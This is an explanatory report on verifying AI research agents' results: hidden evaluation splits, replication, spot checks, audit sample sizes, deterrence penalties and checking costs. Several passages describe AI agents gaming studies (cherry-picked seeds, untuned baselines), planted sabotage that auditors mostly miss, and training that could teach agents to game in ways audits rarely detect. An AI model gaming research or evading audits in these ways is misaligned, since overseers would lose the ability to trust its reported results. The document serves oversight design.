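Research agents that search for a long time sometimes end with worse results than they had earlier. The usual explanation is that they overfit the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation with AIRA2, an agent that develops many candidate programs in parallel and builds new ones from the best. They ran it on 30 past Kaggle competitions and compared its final scores with the human entrants' scores.

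Before each search, the researchers divided the labelled data into three parts:

- The agent could see and train on 80%.
- A hidden 10%, the search set, provided the scores that guided the search.
- Another hidden 10%, the selection set, played no part in the search and served only to choose the final program.

They then scored the chosen program on the competition's own test data. They used the same split for every candidate. In a comparison version, the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. The table gives the average percentile on the competition leaderboards, where 100 means beating every other entrant.

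| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and fixed | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| By the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The system did 15.0 points better with hidden evaluation after one day and 19.7 points better after three days, according to the paper's table, though its text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The system kept improving with hidden evaluation but stopped after the first day without it.

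Programs chosen by their search scores kept improving on the test data as the search went on, and their results were nearly the same as those of programs chosen on the untouched selection set. If the system had been overfitting the search set, their test results should have got worse and fallen clearly behind. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline in earlier systems came from noisy evaluation, such as splits that happened to favour a weak program. Some of the "noise" came from bugs. In one case they describe, faulty scoring code gave a program a perfect validation score whatever the data, so no later program could beat it.

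The comparison between the search and selection sets is good evidence that overfitting was small in these runs. It doesn't show which part of the protocol helped most, because the comparison version removed the fixed splits, the hidden labels and the outside scoring all at once. The decline that the researchers set out to explain, from 56.8 to 56.3, is also far smaller than the standard errors of about four points. They add that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

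Both explanations support the same precaution, which is to have a separate service score the agent's work on a fixed data split. An agent that writes its own scoring code can report an inflated number because of a bug or bad luck, even if it hasn't memorised any examples, and a separate service guards against memorisation, bugs and bad luck.

### New examples, new datasets and new tasks

Hidden data come from the same collection as the training data, so a good score on them shows only that the result holds for that collection. Replication on new data or tasks tests whether it also holds elsewhere.

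The mildest version of this test uses new examples from the same source. To check the loss function, the laboratory would collect another 10,000 pictures in the same way and score both existing classifiers on them. Suppose the new classifier's accuracy falls from 83.0% to 80.0%. If the standard one falls from 81.0% to 78.0%, the new pictures are probably harder and the 2.0-point gain remains. If the standard one stays at 81.0%, the original gain came from choices that suited the old pictures. The comparison is fairly precise because both classifiers are scored on the same pictures. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the pictures, the 95% margin on the difference is about 0.6 points.

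Human researchers' results have mostly survived this test. Recht and colleagues (2019), cited by Bertran and colleagues, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell noticeably, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. One possible reason is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so one is less likely to win by luck. However, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that tuning a model's settings on validation data often overfits, usually mildly, but sometimes badly enough to pick settings worse than the defaults.

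A stronger test uses new datasets. The laboratory would train classifiers with both loss functions on datasets such as medical scans and satellite images, with several seeds and equal tuning. If the gain disappears, the original 83.0% may still be correct, but the agent's general claim is too broad. One failure may reflect something peculiar to that dataset, so the laboratory needs several datasets. Somebody other than the agent should choose them before seeing any results, because an agent that tries 20 datasets can report only the five where its method did better.

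The seventh model in the study by Aggarwal and colleagues played a similar role. Their method was meant to predict scores for untested models, so the number of models mattered, and more tasks from the same six models would not have exposed the failure.

Even with a new dataset, test answers can leak in two ways: the language model may have memorized material that was public before its training ended, or the agent may download a classifier that was already trained on the test pictures. Bertran and colleagues prevented the second kind of leak on ImageNet by making the agents train classifiers from scratch.

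Tasks created after a language model's training cutoff help test whether it solved older tasks by remembering them from training. A lower success rate on the newer tasks is hard to interpret, because they may also be harder. Suppose an agent solves 60% of older tasks and 45% of newer ones. The laboratory could give both sets to a model whose training ended before either existed. If that model solves 50% and 40%, its ten-point drop can't be due to memory. Memory could then account for about five points of the agent's 15-point drop, assuming the added difficulty affects both models equally.

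Taking test questions from recent papers doesn't help if the agent can look up the answers. Fei and colleagues took their open-ended tasks from papers published in 2024 or later and withheld the papers' methods and conclusions. In one run, an agent with web access found the source paper anyway and noted that its design was easy to replicate. It then used a different method, but reached the right conclusion and got full marks. Papers from 2024 may also be in the training data of newer models, which Fei and colleagues accept they can't rule out. Unpublished questions, like the ones Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, reduce both risks, but each is useful only until someone publishes the answer.

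## Which studies should humans check, and how many?

Programs and AI agents can apply most of the checks described so far to every study, but people have time to examine only a few studies. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A laboratory needs a short procedure that a person can apply to one study, and a rule for choosing which studies to check.

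### A spot check, step by step

In a *spot check*, a person follows one important number from the paper back to the raw data. For the loss-function study, the steps would be:

1. **Choose one headline number.** The checker picks a result that the conclusion depends on, such as the 83.0%. If there are several, the checker draws one by lot so that the agent can't predict the choice.
2. **Trace it to a run.** The provenance record should lead to a single run in the log, with the hashes of its script and pictures.
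3. **Open the raw outputs.** The run should have saved the classifier's answer for each of the 10,000 test pictures. The checker counts the correct answers, which should come to 8,300, and looks at some of the pictures beside their labels.
4. **Compare the code with the text.** The checker reads the lines that load the pictures, compute the loss and count the correct answers, and confirms that both loss functions had the same training time and tuning.
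5. **Rerun one cell.** The checker regenerates one entry in the results table from scratch, preferably with a fresh seed.
6. **Ask for the runs not reported.** If the log or the expected-run manifest lists 40 seeds and the paper mentions one, the checker asks for the other 39 results.

The second step exposes a number that no run produced, and the third exposes a wrong metric. Reading the code can reveal a leak or an undescribed step, and the unreported runs reveal a lucky seed. The check still misses faults in parts of the study the checker didn't choose. If two of a paper's 20 headline numbers are wrong, a number picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of them.

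### How often people find the fault

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do at a longer version of this task. One researcher carried out ten projects honestly, then produced 12 more versions with deliberate faults that changed the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits, with 90 minutes of working time for each. They had the report, code, results and logs, plus two audits written by an AI model. They could also use AI assistants and run experiments.

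Each auditor gave a probability that the study was faulty. If 50% or more counts as a flag, the auditors flagged the faulty studies in 30 of 55 audits (55%) and the honest ones in 17 of 49 (35%). A randomly chosen audit of a faulty study had a 59% chance of giving a higher probability than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the uncertainty range of 37% to 77%.

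Auditors did worse at saying what was wrong. The 12 faulty studies contained 33 planted faults, and because several people audited each study, there were 155 chances to identify one. Auditors fully identified the fault in 27 of these (17%) and partly identified it in 14. Sixteen of the 33 faults were not even partly identified by any auditor.

An expert with unlimited thinking time planted these faults and wanted them to stay hidden, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to find. But the auditors had been told that half the studies were faulty, which probably made them more alert than someone who expects to find nothing. The honest studies may also have contained real mistakes, so some of the false alarms may have been reasonable suspicions.

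Several short audits may be better than one long one. The auditors recorded their findings every 30 minutes, so Shenoy and colleagues could compare three people's first half-hours with one person's full 90 minutes. On the 17 most serious faults, with half credit for partial identification, the three short audits together scored 39% and the single long one scored 25%. The comparison assumes someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from three reports. The auditors also knew they had 90 minutes, so they may have worked differently from people who had only 30.

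The strongest AI models did at least as well as people, even though the models couldn't run experiments. Weaker models did about as well as people or worse. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults on average, though with so few studies the difference from the human figure could be due to chance. People and models also found different faults, which is a reason to use both. Together, they still failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 faults.

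The results don't show which steps of a spot check help most. Auditors ran experiments or reanalyzed the data in 53% of the more accurate half of the audits and 57% of the less accurate half. Auditors who had done several audits and learned the right answers afterwards showed no clear improvement.

### How many studies to check

Suppose a share *p* of studies are faulty, and a check of a faulty study spots the fault with probability *d*. A check of a randomly chosen study then finds a fault with probability *pd* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *pd*. If the checks are independent, the chance that *n* of them all find nothing is

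(1 − pd)ⁿ.

To have a chance *c* of finding at least one fault, the laboratory needs this to be no more than 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − pd),

rounded up to a whole number.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give a table of audit numbers that matches this formula with *d* equal to 1. For a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of detection, the formula gives ln 0.01 / ln 0.75, or 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so 17 are needed, as in their table. They suggest 17 audits as a modest budget for three months.

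The number of audits needed rises quickly when checks sometimes miss faults. The next table shows how many are needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one fault. Its last column uses the 17% detection rate for a single planted fault in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment. A checker would have a better chance of finding at least one fault in a study with several.

| Share of studies that are faulty | Every check spots the fault | Half do | 17% do |
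|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 182 | 540 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 | 269 |
| 25% | 17 | 35 | 107 |

Halving the chance of spotting a fault roughly doubles the number of audits needed, so a laboratory may gain as much from better checks as from more of them. The formula also assumes that missing one fault doesn't make missing another more likely. If all the faulty studies contain a kind of leak that the checker doesn't recognise, that person won't find it however many studies they check.

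### What a clean set of audits means

If *n* perfect audits of randomly chosen studies find no faults, the share of faulty studies is probably low, but it need not be zero. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Forty clean audits therefore give a limit of about 7.5% (the exact figure is 7.2%). To bring the limit down to 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 clean audits.

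If checks miss some faults, the limit becomes about 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the fraction of faults that a check detects. If each check detects half the faults, 40 clean audits are compatible with a fault rate of about 15%. *d* matters as much as *n*. The laboratory can estimate *d* by including studies with planted faults among those it gives the checkers.

A large audit can still be too weak to find a serious problem. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a method for auditing benchmarks and simulates how often it would detect an unfair advantage of ten percentage points. With 200 audited items, the method's full decision rule detected the advantage in 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. A clean result from such an audit would be almost no evidence that the advantage was absent.

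### Random and risk-targeted audits

Suppose a laboratory has 400 studies, of which 12 are gamed, and people have time for 40 audits. Assume for now that every audit of a gamed study finds the gaming. If the laboratory chooses the 40 studies at random, the chance of missing all 12 gamed ones is

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (349/389) ≈ 0.28,

so it finds at least one with 72% probability. The sample-size formula gives 70%, because it ignores the fact that the laboratory won't audit the same study twice. On average the 40 audits find 1.2 gamed studies.

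Now suppose the laboratory has a risk score based on warning signs, and 7 of the 12 gamed studies are among the 40 with the highest scores. It audits 20 of those 40, chosen at random, and 20 of the other 360. The chance of missing all seven gamed studies in the high-scoring group is 0.4%, and the chance of missing all five among the other 360 is 75%. The chance of missing all 12 is therefore 0.3%, so the chance of finding at least one is 99.7%. The average number found rises to 3.8.

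The advantage remains when the audits are imperfect.

| Chance that an audit spots the gaming | 40 random audits find at least one | 20 high-risk and 20 other audits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 46% | 89% |
| 17% | 19% | 49% |

The laboratory could instead spend all 40 audits on the 40 highest-scoring studies. With perfect audits, it would find seven gamed studies, more than with any other split in this example. But it would miss the five with low scores and have no way of learning that they exist. If the score doesn't account for poorly tuned baselines, for instance, only audits of low-scoring studies can reveal the omission. Operators who learn what raises the score can also avoid the warning signs without improving the research.

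Risk-targeted audits alone also give a misleading picture of the overall rate. The 20 high-risk audits would find gaming in about 17.5% of cases, which would suggest 70 gamed studies among the 400 instead of 12. A fair estimate weights each group by its size. If the laboratory finds three gamed studies in the 20 high-risk audits and one in the other 20, the estimate is

(3/20) × 40 + (1/20) × 360 = 24.

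Twenty audits of the larger group are too few for a precise estimate, since each gamed study found there adds 18 to the estimated total. Even if all 20 were clean, up to about 14% of that group, or 50 studies, could still be gamed. A laboratory that mainly wants to know the overall rate should move more of its audits to the random share.

Bodkin and colleagues also want some audits chosen at random, either across the whole organisation or within each part of it. Under their rules, auditors may drop a study after a first look if the risk seems low, but they must complete every randomly selected audit. Otherwise the auditors' judgement of risk would affect which studies stay in the random sample. The results of random and risk-targeted audits would be reported separately.

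### Choosing the warning signs

A surprising result may be only a weak warning sign. Before the researcher ran six of the honest projects in Shenoy and colleagues' study, several researchers predicted the results. On average they got 40% of the answers fully right and 28% partly right, weighted by importance. If honest results surprise experts this often, a score based on surprise will flag many sound studies. A number that nobody can trace, a missing run or a disagreement between two checkers is a more specific sign and easier to follow up.

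Some warning signs appear while the agent is still working. *MatHarness* (2026), an AI research system for materials science, starts an audit after events such as repeated failures, contradictory evidence, a new scientific claim or an attempt to end the research. It also recalculates the key energies with different software at regular intervals. The auditing program can request a missing test, reject a claim or refer the decision to a person.

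People can also check every study at a few decisive points instead of examining some studies at the end. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on economic and health research with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one version, a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from effect, and publication, while fixed programs prepared the data and computed the estimates. In the other version, the language model wrote the code for both steps and nobody approved anything.

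Three experts found critical failures in 16 of 100 studies with these controls and 72 of 100 without them. They agreed with each other fairly well (kappa = 0.67). Even with the controls, 35% of studies lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, so the 16% doesn't include every serious weakness. The main comparison changed the programs and the human approvals together, but a further test of 80 studies suggested that each helped separately. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the approvals took or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

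### Auditing the people who direct the agents

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. They worry that staff will approve AI agents' work without anyone having understood it. They analysed public code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for code changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Contributors were also submitting much more code, so reviewers may be spreading similar effort over more lines.

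The auditors first study the design, code, results and history of the work without telling the staff responsible. They then call the staff to a meeting at short notice, which might last up to 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination of a thesis. The staff may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect of the work, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field knows.

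For the loss-function study, the auditors might ask how many seeds the agent ran, how it tuned the baseline and what happened in the failed runs. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the organisation must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the staff have filled the gap in their understanding. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

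The 17 audits in Bodkin and colleagues' table are meant to detect this kind of failure, which differs from a wrong result. A researcher who understands a study thoroughly may still have overlooked a leak, or may know that 83.0% was the best of 40 seeds and not say so. To catch either problem, a comprehension audit would need to be combined with a spot check. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used the procedure in practice yet and that the grading rules need refinement.

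### When audits deter gaming

Audits can also discourage gaming in the studies that nobody checks. Suppose gaming a study brings a gain *g*, the laboratory audits each study with probability *a*, an audit spots gaming with probability *d*, and the penalty is *F*. Gaming stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

adF > g.

If 40 of 400 studies are audited at random, *a* is 0.1. To deter gaming, the penalty must then be more than ten times the gain if the audits are perfect, and more than 20 times if they catch only half the gaming. Withdrawing the credit for a gamed study is far too small a penalty.

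*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a general version of this problem, in which people or firms report something about themselves to obtain a payment. In its simplest example, an honest low report earns 1 and a high report earns 2. An audit always exposes a false high report, which then incurs a penalty of 4. If the auditor checks high reports with probability *p*, a false one earns 2 − 4*p* on average, which is more than the honest 1 when *p* is below 1/4. Everyone with a low value therefore lies below that threshold, and nobody does above it.

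Raising the penalty allows fewer audits. If the penalty in the example doubles to 8, the threshold falls to 1/8. But an audit budget that is too small may deter nobody. With 400 participants and the original penalty, checking the required quarter of them takes 100 audits. With 100 or fewer, one stable outcome is that everyone makes a high report, because the audits are spread over all 400 and no individual gains by becoming honest. A laboratory with a small audit budget may therefore get better results by thoroughly checking one type of claim, such as claims to beat the best existing method.

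High penalties are dangerous when audits raise false alarms. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest study with probability *f*, honest work also carries an expected penalty, and the condition becomes

a(d − f)F > g.

With the flag rates from Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, *d* is 0.55 and *f* is 0.35, so if one study in ten is audited, the penalty must be about 50 times the gain, *g*. An honest researcher would then lose about 1.7 times *g* per study on average. A penalty should therefore require a specific, confirmed fault, never just an auditor's suspicion.

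Repeated audits raise the chance of a false alarm. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated honest participants whose reports varied by chance. Each audit had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but over four audits between 16.5% and 19.5% of participants set off at least one alarm. Dividing the permitted 5% among the four audits reduced this to 6.5% or less, but the stricter standard also makes real gaming harder to detect.

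Letting researchers reply before a verdict is final removes some false alarms. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a case from the ICML reproduction challenge in which the organisers withdrew a finding against a paper because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. At MLSys 2026, authors fixed or explained problems that an agent had found, and some supplied training logs for it to review.

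The evidence that a few audits can deter careless research comes mainly from a simulation. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, modelled 100 competing research groups. Groups that took less care published more, and the most productive groups were the most likely to produce new groups with the same habits. Without audits, almost every simulation ended with the highest possible rate of false findings. When auditors examined 1.94% of papers, 95% of the simulations avoided this. Each audit covered one established group's work, and the auditors closed the group if its rate of false findings was in the worst third.

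Most of the benefit arose because the audited groups and the groups connected to them took more care. But Barnett and colleagues built this improvement into the simulation, so the result shows what would happen if audits changed behaviour and isn't evidence that they do. They say only a trial can settle the question.

### Can a penalty influence an AI agent?

An agent has no salary or career to lose, so a bad record matters to its behavior only if it affects the agent's training or people's willingness to accept its work. Das and colleagues assume that participants know the audit rates and choose whatever benefits them most, which may not accurately describe a language model that has read about audits in its instructions.

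In training, the inequality can apply even if the agent knows nothing about the audits. If the developer rewards good results and subtracts a penalty whenever an audit finds gaming, then over many studies training will favour honest work only if the average penalty for gaming exceeds the average gain. Every copy of the trained agent inherits the resulting change, whereas auditing one human research group may have little effect on others.

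Training of this kind penalises only the gaming that auditors find. Suppose auditors check one study in ten, the penalty is 20 times the gain, and the agent can game a study in two ways. In the studies they check, auditors detect the first way 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The expected penalty is 1.6 times the gain for the first and 0.2 times for the second, so training discourages the first but still rewards the second. The resulting agent could game studies less often but in ways that are harder to detect. Keeping some audit methods out of training would let the laboratory test for this.

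Rejecting the work puts the pressure on the people who run the agent. If an audit finds a gamed study, the laboratory can suspend that version of the agent and recheck its earlier studies, so the operator has a reason to look for faults before the audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. They want a failed audit to delay the organisation's release but not harm anyone's performance review, so that staff have less reason to hide what they don't understand.

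## What does each check cost?

A laboratory that audits one study in ten must also pay for logs, reruns and reimplementations. These checks require compute (mostly time on graphics processors), model use (fees for the text an AI agent reads and writes), people's hours, storage, and data that the research agent can't train on. Researchers have measured only some of these.

### Reproduction by agents

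*RECLAIM* gives the most detailed cost figures. Each paper came with a grant of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a graphics processor made for AI work. The researchers priced an H100-hour at $2, so the largest grant was worth $192. They measured the hours and the amount of text, but the dollar figures are partly estimates, because the experiments and three of the four models ran on a publicly funded cluster. The researchers priced the use of those three models at the vendors' list rates.

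| Agent | Graphics processors | Model use | Total | Per attempt | Per confirmed reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $1,338 | $15 | $1,353 | $13.66 | $50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $798 | $237 | $1,035 | $10.45 | $80 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $529 | $82 | $611 | $6.17 | $61 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1,112 | $725 | $1,837 | $18.56 | $80 |
| All four | $3,776 | $1,059 | $4,835 | $12.21 | $66 |

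MiniMax-M2.7 was the cheapest per attempt, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the cheapest per success. The totals leave out the AI auditor's fees and the time of the three people who graded the attempts.

The agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours they were granted, or 18.5%, partly because the grants were larger than the experiments needed. But they also used only 41% of the roughly 4,615 hours that the researchers estimated four agents would need to run each of the 100 experiments once (1,154 hours per agent). Many attempts therefore cost little because the agent stopped early or ran something smaller. A laboratory that requires the full experiment can expect to pay more than $12, since the estimated hours alone come to about $23 per paper, before any debugging.

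Larger compute grants wouldn't have solved the problem. On the 12 papers with 96-hour grants, the agents used 6.2% of the compute they were given and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. That is about $570 of processor time for one success.

Reproducing a whole paper costs far more than reproducing one result. SAI, a group that reviews papers by running their experiments, examined the 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 papers exceeded $100,000, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Reproducing those 17 alone would cost more than $1.7 million, so the figures may be estimates rather than what SAI spent.

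### People's hours

Few publications report how long people take to reproduce a paper. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), researchers allotted 40 hours to each AI article. They finished all the experiments for 3 of 22 articles, and only one of those took less than 40 hours. At $100 an hour, 40 hours of work costs $4,000.

Averaging only the finished attempts would underestimate the time needed to reproduce a paper, because it leaves out the hardest papers. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) avoids this by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. An attempt that has lasted 40 hours without success is recorded as "more than 40 hours", so it still contributes to the estimate.

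AI assistance probably substantially reduces the time needed to reproduce results. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), researchers estimate that an AI agent cut their effort to between a quarter and a sixth of what it would have been, for about $34 in model fees across all their case studies. The hours with the agent include reviewing and correcting its code. The researchers estimated the hours without it from memories of similar work, so they don't claim to have measured the speedup.

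Checking an agent's paper can take much longer than producing it. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) estimated that a paper by an early research agent cost $6 to $15 and required about 3.5 hours of human work. Forty hours of checking would be more than 11 times as much human work, although the agent's experiments were simple and would probably take less time to reproduce than those in a typical paper.

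Human audits range from the 90 minutes that Shenoy and colleagues allowed to the more than 100 hours that Kirgis and colleagues spent on logs. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose include a 90-minute meeting. If two auditors and three staff attended each one, 17 meetings a quarter would take about 128 person-hours. The auditors would also need time to study each piece of work beforehand and to learn the organisation's methods and systems.

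### Storage and withheld data

Text logs are small. *RECLAIM*'s agents wrote an average of about 145,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 0.6 megabytes. The outputs of their commands add to this, but trained models and datasets take up far more space. *RECLAIM* saves storage by deleting the agent's installed software and any oversized files after each attempt. It keeps a record of the software environment, but anyone rerunning the work has to rebuild that environment.

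Sequestered data costs little to store, but the research agent can't learn from it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues withheld 20% of the labelled training data from their agent, while the systems they compared it with could train on all of it. Scoring also took compute, because each candidate program ran in a container with its own graphics processor.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much the classifier would have gained from the extra examples. Suppose its error rate falls in proportion to n^(−0.2), where *n* is the number of training pictures. With 80% of the pictures, an error of 19% becomes

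19% × 0.8^(−0.2) ≈ 19.9%,

so accuracy falls from 81.0% to about 80.1%. The exponent is an assumption, and the loss would be larger for a small dataset on a steeper curve. In the loss-function study, both classifiers would lose accuracy, so the comparison between them might change very little. The laboratory could also retrain the final classifier on all the data, but it would then have no hidden pictures left to score it on.

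### Cheaper reruns

A checker can often test a claim by running only the cheapest experiment that still supports it, instead of repeating the whole study. *RECLAIM* takes this approach and estimates that, for a paper on models that link images and text, the experiment needs 0.07 H100-hours, or about 14 cents. That experiment doesn't check the paper's largest models or its other datasets. The agent that did the research shouldn't choose the experiment, because it could pick the one setting in which its method works.

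Suppose the loss-function study consisted of 80 training runs, 40 seeds for each of two loss functions, and each run cost $2.50. Rerunning the full study would cost $200, but the checker has several cheaper options.

| Substitute | Compute | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Four fresh seeds for each loss function | $20 | The ability to detect gains much smaller than 1.3 points |
| One fresh seed for each loss function | $5 | The ability to tell a 2-point gain from chance |
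| The first tenth of one training run | 25 cents | Evidence about the final accuracy |
| The stretch between two of 20 saved checkpoints | 13 cents | Evidence about the rest of the run |
| Scoring the saved classifier | A few cents | Evidence about how the agent trained it |

The first row follows from the variation between seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.9 points, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of 0.9 × √(2/4), or 0.64 points, and a 95% margin of about 1.3. Four fresh seeds for each loss function are therefore usually enough to tell a real gain of 2.0 points from no gain, but too few to check a claimed gain of 0.5.

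To rerun the first tenth of training, the checker starts the original program, stops it a tenth of the way through, and compares the accuracy at that point with the log. Setting the program to train for a tenth as long could give a different result, because many programs lower the learning rate on a schedule tied to the total length.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the classifier saved partway through training. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the stretch of training that leads to the next, and compares the result with the agent's saved copy. The checker should pick the stretch at random after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent can't prepare for it. If the agent faked one of the 20 stretches, checking a single stretch has a 5% chance of finding it. This check won't reveal that the agent trained on leaked test pictures, because every stretch will still match if the agent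 really ran the training.

For some papers, the main expense is access to a commercial language model. In the ICML challenge, Hugging Face also let participants substitute a similar open model and still earn full marks, provided they documented the change and the original model wasn't the paper's own contribution. This lowers the cost, but if the result then fails, the substitute model may be the reason.

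A laboratory can also run the cheap test on every study and save the full rerun for those that fail. With a $20 test, a $200 rerun and a 15% failure rate, the average cost is $20 + 0.15 × $200 = $50 per study. The studies that pass don't get a full rerun, though, and the organisers of the ICML challenge found that some counterexamples appeared only in long experiments.

### A monthly budget

A hypothetical laboratory's agents complete 100 studies a month at $200 of compute each, or $20,000 in total. The laboratory logs every study, reruns them all with a tenth of the original compute, reimplements ten and has people audit five. Model use costs $3 per rerun, close to *RECLAIM*'s average of $2.67 per attempt. The other unit costs are assumptions, including $100 an hour for researchers' time.

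| Check | Assumptions for each study | Machines | Hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log 100 studies | 20 GB kept for a year at 2 cents per GB per month; $5 for an AI model to read the log | $980 | 0 | $980 |
| Rerun 100 at reduced scale | $20 of compute; $3 of model use | $2,300 | 0 | $2,300 |
| Investigate 15 failed reruns | 2 hours | $0 | 30 | $3,000 |
| Reimplement 10 | $100 of compute; $10 of model use; 2 hours to resolve differences | $1,100 | 20 | $3,100 |
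| Audit 5 | 8 hours | $0 | 40 | $4,000 |
| All checks | | $4,380 | 90 | $13,380 |

Checking would therefore add 67% to the cost of the research, and people's time makes up two thirds of the bill. The next table shows the effect of doubling one assumption at a time.

| Assumption doubled | New total |
|---|---|
| Cost of an hour of researchers' time, to $200 | $22,380 |
| Hours per audit, to 16 | $17,380 |
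| Failed reruns to investigate, to 30 | $16,380 |
| Scale of the reruns, to 20% | $15,380 |
| Hours per reimplementation, to 4 | $15,380 |
| Compute per reimplementation, to $200 | $14,380 |
| Storage per study, to 40 GB | $13,860 |

The cost of researchers' time affects the total most, because three of the five checks depend on it. The scale of the reruns matters more if the laboratory considers full reruns. Full reruns would cost $20,300 instead of $2,300 and raise the total to $31,380, more than the cost of the research itself. If each study used $2,000 of compute instead of $200, and compute for reruns and reimplementations rose in proportion, checking would cost $40,380, but only about 20% of the research budget.

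### The cost of false alarms

The budget allows for 15 failed reruns, but other automated checks can produce far more warnings. The code-auditing agent that Iversen and colleagues tested flagged a median of seven discrepancies per paper. At that rate, it would flag about 700 in 100 studies. If a person took ten minutes to read each one, the work would take 117 hours and cost $11,700, almost as much as all the checks in the budget.

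Reviewers judged 10% of the findings they examined incorrect or trivial, so about 12 of those hours would go to such findings. Most of the time would go to real discrepancies that may not affect the conclusion. Iversen and colleagues rated 388 of the 609 discrepancies as high or medium severity, so reading only those would cut the time to about 75 hours. About half of the findings also came with a small program that tests them, which should save more time.

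Automated checking is becoming much cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well AI models find errors in policy-evaluation papers. The lowest price at which a model could find half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. In July 2026, one model found 99% of the errors in a set of papers with one error each. They checked whether reported errors were real only for an earlier model, so it's unclear how many false alarms the newer one raises. If a laboratory runs such a model on every study, the model's fees may be small compared with the cost of paying people to read the results.

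False alarms also take up the time of researchers whose work is questioned. If an author spends four hours answering a mistaken refutation and an organiser spends two hours reviewing it, a test that used $12 of compute has cost $600 in people's time. The checker can reduce this cost by repeating a failed test before contacting anyone and by sending the exact command and output with the complaint.

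### Who pays

In the ICML challenge, participants paid much of the cost. Hugging Face offered $20 of processor credit to each of the first 750 people who asked, and $4,000 of credit in prizes. That comes to at most $19,000, or about $2.80 for each of the 6,816 logbooks. At *RECLAIM*'s rate, $20 buys ten H100-hours. Participants who used more had to find other funding, and many presumably paid their own model fees.

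Public money paid for much of *RECLAIM*, through a computing cluster that the US National Science Foundation and the state of Illinois support. The researchers still left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost. They also excluded papers whose experiments needed a paid model service, including 15 in the pool they checked by hand. If other checkers make the same choice, research that depends on commercial models will get less scrutiny.

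Journals and conferences rely on volunteers, who rarely have time to study unfamiliar code. It would be fairer for the people who run research agents to pay for checks, since they benefit from the output and can keep records most easily while the work is under way. *RECLAIM* could take only 20 of its 100 compute estimates directly from the papers and had to work out the other 80.

A laboratory that pays its own auditors can pressure them to overlook problems. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the audited laboratory should not choose its auditors. A conference could similarly charge a fee with each submission and assign the checker itself, although a fee large enough for a full reproduction would exclude many researchers. At the prices in the budget, a fee of $23 per paper would cover a reduced-scale rerun, but not the time a person would need to investigate a failed one.

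## Which gaming survives full reproduction?

Rerunning and reimplementing every study in full would still miss some gaming. Reproduction tests whether a procedure yields a number, and a procedure can yield the same number every time without answering the research question. Suppose an agent's protocol is to train with the standard loss function once, at the default learning rate, and with the new one at 30 rates, keeping the best result. Anyone who follows the protocol will get about 81% with the standard function and 83% with the new one, but will learn very little about which is better.

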